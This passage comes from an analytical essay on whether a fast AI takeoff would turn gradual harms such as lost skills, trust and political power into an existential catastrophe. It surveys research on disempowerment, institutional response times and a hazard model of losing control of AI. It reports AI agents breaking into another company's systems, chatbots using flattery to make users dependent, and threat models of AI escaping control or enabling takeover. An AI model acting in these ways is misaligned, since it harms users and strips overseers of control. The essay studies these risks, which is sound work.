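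Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers a definition based on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Roughly, an existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. One version compares expected value at two times, which can be far apart. If a harm removes 2 percent of the remaining value every year, no single year looks catastrophic, but more than half the value is gone after 35 years. Greaves suggests a threshold of 90 percent, which this harm would reach after 114 years, but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable.

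A slow process may even contain the moment that Ord asks for, when recovery stops being possible, and people might not notice it passing. The argument from definition therefore excludes little, though it's right that a long list of harms isn't necessarily a catastrophe.

A paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describes ways humanity might survive AI. In one of them, technical limits stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that such limits protect people only from decisive risks, not accumulative ones, which she also calls "aggregative" risks. Weaker AI could still spread through many connected institutions and make them fragile, until some shock brought them down together.

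She also thinks the paper's list of existential outcomes is too short. If AI systems competed with people for resources, people might survive with lives so poor that the result was about as bad as extinction.

### Skills, trust and power

A more serious objection is that a society could lose a great deal and still get it back, because people can relearn skills and rebuild institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people's loss of influence as existential only if every realistic means of restoring it has gone for good. People who depend on machines may still have the right to make the important decisions, other systems they could switch to, or institutions that can change the arrangement. Failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent.

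Greaves would relax the test a little. In one of her examples, a dictatorship takes over the world, and people have about a 1 percent chance of ever overthrowing it. She counts this as a catastrophe because, although escape is still possible, the takeover has destroyed nearly all of the expected value. In another example, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows, and everyone else still reasonably hopes to be free. People can therefore mistake a permanent loss for a temporary one, or the reverse. To tell which it is, they have to examine the obstacles to recovery, because the severity of the damage doesn't determine whether it is permanent.

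*Lost skills* fail the test by a wide margin. Every child is born unable to read, so schools already start again with each generation. If all the adults in a country forgot how to write an essay, their children could still learn, given books, a reason to learn, and teachers, who could come from abroad or be AI tutors. Surgery would take much longer to recover if no experienced surgeons were left, but earlier surgeons developed it without anyone to teach them. The reason to learn might be the hardest part to restore, because few people will spend years on a skill that a machine performs better, though they may not miss such a skill much. Judgement is an exception, because people need it to decide which other skills are worth recovering.

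*Lost trust* is harder to repair, because people have to rebuild it together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a society can keep its equipment, experts and knowledge and still lose the ability to mobilise them. Distrust can also sustain itself. If people avoid the courts because they think judges are corrupt, good lawyers may not want to become judges, and the courts get worse. But many people already live in countries where hardly anyone trusts the government, and they still protest, start newspapers and sometimes change the government. People may also go on cooperating locally when national institutions fail, which gives them a base for rebuilding trust. Low trust could last for generations and do great harm without meeting the test.

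Lost political power comes closest to being catastrophic in kind, because it can be hard to reverse. People trying to regain power have opponents, who may control the police, whereas nobody tries to stop a student from learning to write again. But Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and he calls the case for expecting this speculative.

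People can also lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a city council that no longer understands the software that schedules its buses has, in one sense, lost control of the timetable. But it still controls public transport if it can decide what the buses are for and replace a supplier that doesn't deliver.

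Experiments on feeds and chatbots leave a gap in the amplification claim. They mostly measure skills and attitudes, which people can recover. Loss of power is the harm that might be permanent, but almost nobody has measured it. Weakened judgement could lead to a permanent loss if people gave away power they could never get back. The permanence would then come from the transfer of power, and people with excellent judgement could lose power just as permanently if someone took it by force.

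### Thresholds without numbers

Kasirzadeh's account depends on critical thresholds, but she leaves their values open, which makes her hypothesis hard to refute. If society hasn't collapsed by 2040, the threshold may just be further off. She proposes to set thresholds using risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and continual monitoring. She also acknowledges that researchers still need to model how harms affect one another through feedback, check those models against historical data, and identify signs that a threshold is approaching.

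Waiting for trouble is a poor way to tell whether a system is vulnerable, as Vredenburgh's main example shows. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures of the kind that lead governments to tighten the rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point, after which it was vulnerable to a financial crisis. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

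A court or tax office could run a simple stress test by switching off its AI for a week and counting what goes wrong. If the staff did worse each year, that would be direct evidence that they were losing the ability to manage without it.

Real shocks could provide another test. If AI is wearing down resilience, regions that use it heavily should take longer to recover from blackouts and cyberattacks than similar regions that use it less, and the difference should grow. In many models, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances when it is close to a tipping point. If recovery times stayed the same for ten years while the use of AI multiplied, that would count strongly against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. If recovery times lengthened, researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as ageing power lines.

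*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends replacing the unanswerable question of whether AI will end humanity with narrower ones: how likely people are to detect a particular danger while they can still act, how likely their response is to work if they do, and how likely essential services are to return after a particular kind of disruption. It warns that recovery from local incidents doesn't directly show how the world would recover from a much larger disaster.

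Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, want similar precision in studies of individual users. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic answer may be acceptable by itself, but together the answers make it harder for the user to consider other explanations, an effect that tests of single answers would miss.

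A chatbot that changes its users might not harm them. It could make them more confident or less lonely. Li and colleagues ask researchers to specify the bad outcome and follow people over time to see whether AI use contributes to it. Averages can also mislead by hiding differences between people. In one study they cite, social media use was associated with better mood in some teenagers, worse mood in others, and little or no difference in the rest. Li and colleagues argue that harms shouldn't get less attention just because they are harder to see, but they don't claim that accumulative harms are as severe as existential ones.

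Studies like these could show that harm builds up and that recovery is slowing, but no study of finite length could show that a loss is permanent. That part of the hypothesis will always need an argument about what prevents recovery.

Even if a government knew the threshold, it might not know which decision to stop. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, which, roughly, forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle would probably allow any single new use of AI, because each adds so little risk, but it might forbid all the uses taken together.

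### Institutions that have recovered

Societies have recovered from institutional decay far worse than anything researchers have traced to social media feeds or chatbots. German courts and newspapers served a dictatorship from 1933 to 1945, yet West Germany had a democratic constitution by 1949. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after the death of Francisco Franco, who had ruled the whole country since 1939.

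Both recoveries had help that might be missing after a worldwide loss of power to AI. Foreign armies defeated the German regime and occupied the country, but if every country had lost its institutions, no outsiders would be left to do this. Franco grew old and died, but an automated army and bureaucracy could keep a regime going indefinitely.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a more general reply in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, saying that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." The paper argues that states look after people because they need them, and Duvenaud applies this to the last two or three centuries in the West. He thinks democracy owes more to competition than to moral enlightenment, because schooling and a say in government made a country's people more useful in war and at work.

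If Duvenaud is right, past recoveries are weak evidence about the future. A ruler who let schools and courts decay used to end up with a poorer and weaker country than his rivals had, which gave him or his successors a reason to repair them. A future ruler would have much less reason to do so if machines did the work and the fighting.

But being needed has never guaranteed decent treatment. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved. Rich countries also look after many people who are too old or ill to work, which suggests that laws and moral beliefs give some protection to people whose work isn't needed. Duvenaud's supporters could answer that pensioners are protected because they live among workers who vote and expect to grow old themselves. These explanations are hard to separate using historical evidence, because pensioners have always lived alongside workers.

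The historical record may also make recovery look easier than it is, because historians live in societies that survived. Conquest and disease have destroyed some peoples altogether, so harm can be permanent on a smaller scale. But these peoples mostly faced violence or infection, not a slow decline in their own institutions.

### Is losing power always bad?

Some people accept that humans may lose power permanently but deny that this has to be a catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats weren't necessarily worse off, because the economy was growing, and most other people gained. Similarly, humans could own property and trade with AI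 systems, much as pensioners live on their savings. The AI systems might also have interests that matter morally.

In an earlier comment, on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett objects that "disempowerment" covers very different outcomes. In one, humans receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but have a high standard of living. He considers this acceptable and more or less what AI will lead to by default. Even a small share can be a large income. If the world economy grew 200-fold and the human share fell from all of it to 1 percent, people's total income would still double.

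Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, handing decisions to aligned AI could turn out very well, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. He thinks handing over decisions could even increase people's effective control of their situation. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who observes that self-control is usually good but control over other people often isn't.

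Whether a prosperous but powerless humanity has suffered a catastrophe depends on the definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* would count a permanent loss of all meaningful influence as a catastrophe, even if people lived well, though it accepts that which kinds of influence matter is partly a moral judgement. Greaves wouldn't necessarily count it, since her definition concerns how much value the future contains. She allows that other intelligent beings could replace humans entirely without a catastrophe, provided the future still held many good lives. This disagreement is about values, so evidence about AI can't settle it.

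The main answer to Barnett is that people without power can't be sure of staying prosperous. Aristocrats who lost their privileges could still vote or find work, whereas people with nothing to offer would depend on laws that others could change. Barnett argues that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society, yet the law protects us. A critic in the same discussion asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. The comparison is fair. The law protects one weak person partly because millions of others want the same protection and have the power to insist on it. They would lose that power if everyone became weak together.

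Gradual harms also make a peaceful transfer of power riskier. Davidson's argument applies only if the AI is aligned, and gradual harms can weaken the judgement people need to tell whether it is. People could be content with the transfer and still be wrong about the AI. A transfer that lapsed every few years unless people renewed it would keep many of the benefits Davidson hopes for, and it would not meet the test for a catastrophe as long as people could really refuse to renew it.

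### What speed can change

A fast takeoff could make a gradual harm much larger, but it couldn't make the loss of essay-writing permanent. Whether people can relearn a skill depends on what stops them and has little to do with how quickly they forgot it. A takeoff increases the harm on the left side of the inequality h × T < M, but that is no reason to think there is a limit, M, beyond which recovery is impossible. Some harms may have no such limit.

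Enough harm could be catastrophic without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torment, after which everything returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from human extinction. She calls the case unrealistic and suggests that a definition might require permanence to exclude it. Damage to attention and trust is far smaller in scale, so it would have to be permanent to count as catastrophic.

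Greaves's use of expected value does allow a more moderate form of the amplification claim. Suppose a society that recovers loses nothing in the long run, and one that never recovers loses everything. A slow harm with a 95 percent chance of recovery then destroys 5 percent of the expected value of the future. If a takeoff reduced the chance of recovery to 40 percent, the harm would destroy 60 percent, which is past the lower of her two thresholds.

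Speed would then have turned a bad outcome into a catastrophic one, but only through the obstacle that made recovery so unlikely. That obstacle might be an automated police force, or a society that had tipped into a state nobody could get it out of. Anyone making the amplification claim has to identify such an obstacle and explain why it would last. People who reject the claim still have to take the slow case in this example seriously, because a 5 percent chance of losing everything is worth a great deal of effort to avoid, whatever one calls it.

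## Would people and institutions respond in time?

People and institutions would almost certainly respond to gradual harms from AI, but most of their past responses to slow harms took far longer than a fast takeoff would. In 2026 they have reacted to some AI problems within months, mainly when something went wrong suddenly and it was obvious which company was involved.

### The missing resistance

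In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain many loops in which one harm feeds another, but no negative feedback. Negative feedback is feedback that counteracts a change. Without it, society in these scenarios moves towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people have repeatedly fought over new technology, and he proposes several mechanisms that could change that course.

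People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, who the public blames for a wave of layoffs may matter more politically than what caused it.

Beliefs can turn into organised action. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička suggests that workers threatened by AI may organise better than earlier workers did, because many are highly skilled professionals. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, which psychologists call reactance. An AI assistant that seems to supervise its users could provoke this.

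Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both companies and public debate. This is probably Jedlička's most useful point against the amplification claim, because a region that escaped the harm could help others recover. But Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back on AI to fall behind their rivals, so the differences might not last.

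Several of his mechanisms could just as easily prevent correction. Early choices become hard to reverse once other things depend on them, as with the width of railway tracks. People may become attached to AI companions and defend them. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. Firms and workers whose income depends on AI could also form a powerful bloc, which he calls "AI-loyalists".

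His complaint is a little unfair to the scenarios. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens do resist surveillance, and governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, but argue that AI would weaken all three. The disagreement is about whether resistance would work. The Luddites are not an encouraging example, since Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and the machines stayed in use.

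### When the conflict is the disruption

Jedlička also suggests that conflict over AI could be the main disruption, and that it could start before AI itself is capable of disrupting society. He calls this a *social singularity*, a break in social life that happens because people expect superhuman AI to arrive soon. For example, a government that expected a rival to have superintelligence within a year might seize its own country's AI companies, and workers might strike over jobs they had not yet lost.

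Such a conflict could lead to a backlash that restricted AI so severely that the takeoff never happened, making the prediction of a takeoff self-defeating. Or a government might suppress the revolt and entrench the existing order for decades, perhaps permanently. The second outcome is another way the amplification claim could be true. Sudden job losses could provoke an uprising that slow ones would not, and a frightened government could respond with automated police that later generations couldn't get rid of.

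Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and he accepts that revolts are hard to predict. The protests he lists, which include hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data, are still too small to stop AI from spreading. He also warns that although societies have corrected themselves in the past, they may not manage it with machines smarter than people.

### Dealing with problems as they appear

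Davidson is more relaxed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people can put off much of the work on gradual disempowerment. An AI takeover or a coup might become apparent only when it was too late, and whoever was behind it would fight every attempt to stop it. With a slow problem, people can see what is going wrong and use more powerful AI to respond better than they could today. They also have more incentive to act as the harm grows, and if everyone were losing power, they would all have a reason to stop it.

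He expects the necessary cooperation to be manageable, partly because the few states and companies that lead in AI deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking an agreement.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the harms and coordinate against them. They answer that pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. If voters ask the government to protect jobs, for example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which weakens the protection and raises their profits further. The tobacco industry used its money this way for decades.

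Even a successful remedy can create a new danger. If machines produced most of a country's wealth, the government could tax it and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government's goodwill for their living, but the government would have one less reason to treat them well because it would no longer depend on their taxes.

But tobacco is also evidence against this answer. The companies delayed action for a long time, yet the share of American adults who smoke has fallen by more than two thirds since the mid-1960s. Doctors, courts and voters stayed independent enough to overcome the companies' resistance. It is unclear whether they would keep that independence in a society that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict a protest and stop it before it had any effect.

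People may not respond even when the harm is visible. Davidson describes a scenario that challenges his own view, in which people prefer AI systems that play down the danger and ignore rigorous studies showing that these systems mislead them. Most people would take this public evidence as an attack on their way of life.

A fast takeoff removes much of the time that Davidson's argument relies on. Suppose people notice a harm one third of the way to the point of no return. If reaching that point takes 30 years, they have 20 years left to act, but if it takes two years, they have 16 months. However, a sudden change is easier to notice than a slow one, and more capable AI arrives sooner to help. The argument can still hold, but only if institutions can act within months.

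### How long correction has taken

Britain's first water-powered cotton mill opened at Cromford in 1771, and mills were soon employing large numbers of children. Parliament limited the hours of apprentices in 1802 and banned children under nine from cotton mills in 1819, but it left enforcement to local magistrates, and mill owners widely ignored both laws. Parliament did not create paid government inspectors until the Factory Act of 1833, 62 years after the Cromford mill opened and 31 years after the first of these laws.

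Leaded petrol caused a sudden harm and a slow one, and governments treated them differently. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and within weeks New York City and several other places had banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, a federal committee found no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Meanwhile, small doses from exhaust fumes were damaging children's brains. The federal government didn't order refiners to start reducing the lead until 1973, and didn't ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

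Australia's law barring under-16s from the main social media platforms, the first national age limit of its kind, took effect in December 2025. Instagram had launched 15 years earlier. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study that followed 408 adolescents. Three months after the ban began, more than 85 percent of the under-16s in the study were still using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or those of friends and family.

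Australia's internet regulator came to a similar conclusion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026), and blamed companies for failing to introduce effective age checks. It also found that parents had become less aware of what their children were doing online. But it is harsh to judge any law by its first months, and Britain, France and several other countries that are preparing similar laws may be able to avoid Australia's mistakes.

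The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act unusually early, in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Legislators then had to add a chapter on the general-purpose models behind such products. The law was published in July 2024 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU delayed the rules for many high-risk systems by 16 months, although a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendment postponed the requirements without fixing this.

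| Harm | Starting point | Enforceable limits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in British mills | 1771 | 1833 | 62 years |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1923 | 1973 | 50 years |
| Social media use by Australian children | 2010 | December 2025, with little effect so far | 15 years |
| High-risk uses of AI in the EU | 2021 or earlier | December 2027 | at least 6 years |

The gaps get shorter, but the last two end with a legal deadline, and nobody yet knows when the harm itself will decline. The starting points are also debatable, since a product's launch isn't always the start of its harm. Four well-known cases are not a fair sample, because people remember scandalous delays better than prompt repairs. Still, each gap is at least three times as long as a two-year takeoff. The leaded gasoline case suggests that responses are slow because people argue about the cause when damage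 builds gradually across millions of people, whereas they can act within weeks when workers collapse at a refinery.

### Responses to AI so far

American states have moved faster against OpenAI than they did against Meta. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, a little over three and a half years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Texas sued nine days later (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). When 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), Instagram was 13 years old.

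Part of the reason is that the states had already sued Meta. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the new complaints echo the ones against Meta, and that the eight states share lawyers and large passages of text. This is the kind of negative feedback Jedlička looked for, in which correcting one harm makes the next easier to correct.

The suits mostly concern suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. The allegations also include harm to critical thinking, and the states accuse OpenAI of using flattery and simulated emotion to make users dependent. But these gradual harms are a minor part of the suits, perhaps because a death is easier to prove in court than a loss of judgement. No court has ruled on any of these claims, and OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry.

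A ruling may also come too late to be much use. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is any safer. If the cases take three years, as the 2023 Meta suit did to reach a settlement, they will end in late 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027.

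The response to rogue AI agents has been much quicker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were found to have hacked into Hugging Face. On 29 September, six leading companies signed a safety accord with the White House. By mid-October, states were citing the hack in court, and Idaho warned in its complaint of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

Under the accord, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines fall five to six months after the July incident. The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which fits what happened in July, although the companies may have had other reasons to sign. Faisal (2026)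 reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. The deadlines also don't cover harms to attention, skills or trust.

Public concern about AI rose early. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, within nine months of ChatGPT's release. It was still about half in 2025. The public was therefore uneasy almost three years before the first state sued, and the delay was in acting on that unease.

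### Could AI speed up the response?

If AI shortened the response lag as much as a takeoff sped up the harm, people would be no worse off, as the earlier calculations showed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024), an early framework for the subject, is useful for seeing where AI could help. It describes adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, work out possible responses, put one in place, and measure whether it works.

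AI could clearly speed up the first two steps. A regulator could use it to read every complaint about a chatbot the day it arrived, or to compare a draft law with those of fifty other countries. Schools could give students short weekly tests to complete without AI, use AI to mark them, and detect a decline in writing within a term. Bernardi and colleagues recommend AI-enhanced defence in cybersecurity, where the same system can find a flaw and help repair it.

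The third step is harder to speed up. Suppose a correction takes six years: one to notice the harm, one to design a response, and four to pass the law, survive legal challenges and change what people do. If AI made the first two steps ten times faster, the total would fall only to 4.2 years. To bring it below two years, AI would also have to cut the four years of politics and enforcement by more than half.

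Part of the delay in courts and parliaments protects people. A court has to hear both sides, and a parliament has to persuade the voters who will live under the law. The companies have AI too, and if each side's lawyers used it to file ten times as many documents, a judge would have to read ten times as much or trust a machine's summary.

Trusting an AI's summary is close to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. They expect governments to adopt AI because it can analyse information continuously and put new regulations into effect almost instantly. Officials who tried to check its decisions might need more AI to understand them. If a government kept pace with a takeoff by removing people from its decisions, it would lose some of the human influence that its response was meant to protect.

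Individuals might be able to defend themselves without waiting for a government. In interviews analysed in *Why They Disagree*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun predicts that everyone will have a personal assistant at least as clever as any system trying to manipulate them, and that it will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This defence would work at machine speed, but it might do little about gradual harm, because people could depend too much on the assistant itself and its maker might want them to use it more.

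The same analysis found that experts who disagree about catastrophic risk and about jobs differ mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. Among other things, they disagree about whether job losses will correct themselves without new policies and whether people could recover from AI's failures. Evidence could help answer both questions, but during a takeoff it might arrive too late to inform decisions.

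### Preparing before the harm

Instead of responding faster, people and institutions could prepare more of their response in advance. Bernardi and colleagues call a society *resilient* if it has a strong capacity to carry out the cycle they describe. They expect AI to test this capacity severely because AI changes quickly, could affect society on a large scale, and sometimes causes harm through long, indirect chains of events.

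Preparations are at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning responses to cyberattacks, and teaching people to judge what they see in the media. Only the last has much to do with gradual harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the ability of institutions to recover from disruption, and suggests that managing current AI cyberthreats will be good preparation for the next generation. That may well be true for hacking, where defenders can learn from each attack, but a slow loss of judgement offers fewer such lessons.

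Better measurement could shorten the first step of the cycle. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes choosing proxies for a society's ability to cope with shocks from AI. Kulveit and colleagues would track people's influence, using measures such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. These measures are also proxies, so a government rewarded for improving them might do so without making anyone safer.

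Governments could also agree on a response before they need it. Unemployment insurance already works this way, since payments rise when people lose their jobs, without a new vote. A similar law might require chatbot makers to give students hints rather than answers by default if unaided test scores fell below a set level. Texas is asking for something stricter. It wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models, so that part of the correction would come before the harm.

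Advance rules of this kind would suit a fast takeoff better than lawsuits, and they would be much easier to pass while the pace of change is still manageable, or if governments slowed it. But they would cover only harms that someone had thought to measure. For example, a law written in 2021 to protect people from AI would probably not have mentioned chatbots that encourage delusions.

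## Would a fast takeoff bring other dangers before slow harms build up?

A fast takeoff would probably bring other dangers first. People could lose control of AI, or a small group could use it to seize power, within a year or two, while skills and trust usually take longer to wear away. This counts against the claim that a fast takeoff would amplify slow harms into a catastrophe, but much less against the reverse claim that slow harms come first and leave people less able to handle the takeoff.

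### Too little time for erosion

The invented society normally loses one point of public trust a year. When a takeoff multiplied that harm by ten, the society lost 40 points, because correction took four years. But if the takeoff lasts 18 months and something else settles the society's future at the end of it, the society will have lost only 15 points by then, half of the 30 it could lose and still recover. The takeoff would have to multiply the harm by more than 20 for the loss to reach 30 points before the 18 months are over.

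Chan and colleagues describe several dangers that might decide the outcome before gradual social harms build up. Highly capable AI systems might act against human interests in ways their developers could no longer stop. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack early to prevent that. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade a few key decision-makers. None of these dangers depends on the public first losing the ability to read long texts.

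The objection assumes that a takeoff ends in something decisive, but it might not. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far beyond human ability may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. In that case, people would still run their societies after the takeoff, and the gradual harms would continue, driven by much more capable systems.

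Quick dangers and slow harms may also arrive together. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI could go wrong, suggests that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess" of many harms in a short period, none of them catastrophic alone. In its example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack panics the American government into restricting new models, and the United States and China retreat into secret programmes. Eventually one side thinks it is briefly ahead and strikes. Lost trust helps create the conditions for war in this story.

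### Is a slow takeoff worse for gradual harm?

If gradual harm needs time, a slow takeoff gives it more. Suppose three generations of AI products do one, two and four points of harm a year, and nobody corrects anything. A new generation arrives every six months in a fast takeoff and every five years in a slow one.

| Takeoff | Harm by the end of the takeoff | Harm after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (18 months) | 3.5 points | 57.5 points |
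| Slow (15 years) | 35 points | 35 points |

The slow takeoff does ten times as much harm as the fast one if harm is counted only until the takeoff ends. But over 15 years it does less, because people spend the first ten with milder products, while after the fast takeoff they live with the most harmful generation for 14 years. So longer exposure makes a slow takeoff worse only if gradual harm stops mattering once the takeoff is over, perhaps because more capable AI repairs the damage or because people have already lost control. The figures assume that stronger products do more harm, which no study has shown. If all three generations were equally harmful, the damage after 15 years would be the same at either speed.

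A slow takeoff may also cause less alarm. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They had a single event to worry about, and they knew roughly when it would happen. There is no comparable event when an update gives a feed 0.15 percent more sessions, and every year without a disaster makes the warnings sound more exaggerated. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* contrasts the quick reaction to Covid with the slow one to climate change, and raises the concern that AI could resemble climate change.

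### Why slower may still be safer

In an early essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well. Researchers would know more about the kind of AI they were dealing with, so they could target their safety work better. Concern would spread through society, which might multiply the amount of safety work by hundreds. Competitors would also have time to catch up, which would help preserve the existing balance of power, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord aren't sure that having many rival developers is good overall.

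*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a version of this view that it attributes to OpenAI, without fully endorsing it. Even a slow takeoff can include sudden jumps that safeguards don't keep up with. If progress is also continuous, developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. People also get more rounds of trial and error in deploying AI safely, a process that a fast takeoff would cut short.

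The post adds that a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because regulators and researchers respond best to systems they can see. It therefore concludes that holding AI back now could be a mistake, since unused computing power could pile up and make later progress faster and more sudden. One commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology.

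Most of these arguments are about loss of control. The argument about adaptation also applies to gradual harm, but only if people use the time to adapt, which nobody did in the example of the three generations.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Extra time therefore adds both exposure and a chance to learn. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model that contains both effects. Let F be the capability of the most advanced AI, running from 0 when AI fully automates programming to 1 when it beats top experts at virtually all mental work. Let S be the stock of safety knowledge. The *hazard*, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe in a given month, is

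λ = [p(F) + q(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, p(F), is *state hazard*, the danger from each month that a system of capability F is in use. The second involves *step hazard*, q(F), the danger from each unit of capability gained, because developers are training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. (Gan's own symbols for p and q are h and k, which are unrelated to the h and k of the amplification claim.)

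If nobody learns anything about safety, the danger over the whole takeoff adds up to

H = ∫ p(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ q(F) dF,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1 and t′(F) is the time spent per unit of capability. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Going at half speed doubles the first integral and leaves the second unchanged, because developers still take every step. Slowing down therefore increases the danger unless people learn enough in the extra time.

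Gan's numbers come from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). In it, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control, which corresponds to an H of 1.386. If developers instead pause for 12 months at the start, and each month of continued safety research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining later danger, about 36 percent of that danger is left after a year. This reduces 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first systems are still fairly safe, so the total is 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe falls to 40 percent.

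The AI Futures Project judged that strict safety rules could lower the risk to about 40 percent, and Gan chose the 8.3 percent to match, so this result is not evidence that a pause would work so well. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 75 percent is also a judgement, far above the medians of 5 to 10 percent that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. If safety research achieves nothing, one of the rules Gan studies raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points by stretching the takeoff from 18 months to 30.

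The model counts only loss of control, so it leaves out gradual social harm. Most of that harm would count as state hazard, because it builds up while people use AI. But S would then have to stand for a different kind of knowledge, since research on controlling AI systems won't help a student learn to write. People would need better products, better laws and experience of how AI affects them, and much of that comes only from using it.

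Such lessons may also go out of date, which could make safety research less effective. In Gan's analysis, a year's pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if all the knowledge stays useful, but by 44 if half of it is lost during the takeoff.

In the model, the danger from a step depends on its size and not its speed, though Gan acknowledges that faster steps might be more dangerous. This leaves out the central idea of the amplification claim, that people may cope worse with the same change when it comes faster. The main version also excludes anything that happens after the takeoff ends, which would leave out most of the harm in the fast case of the three generations. It assumes that companies follow the rules, and it includes a rival country only as a limit on how long the leader can delay.

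### When slow harm comes first

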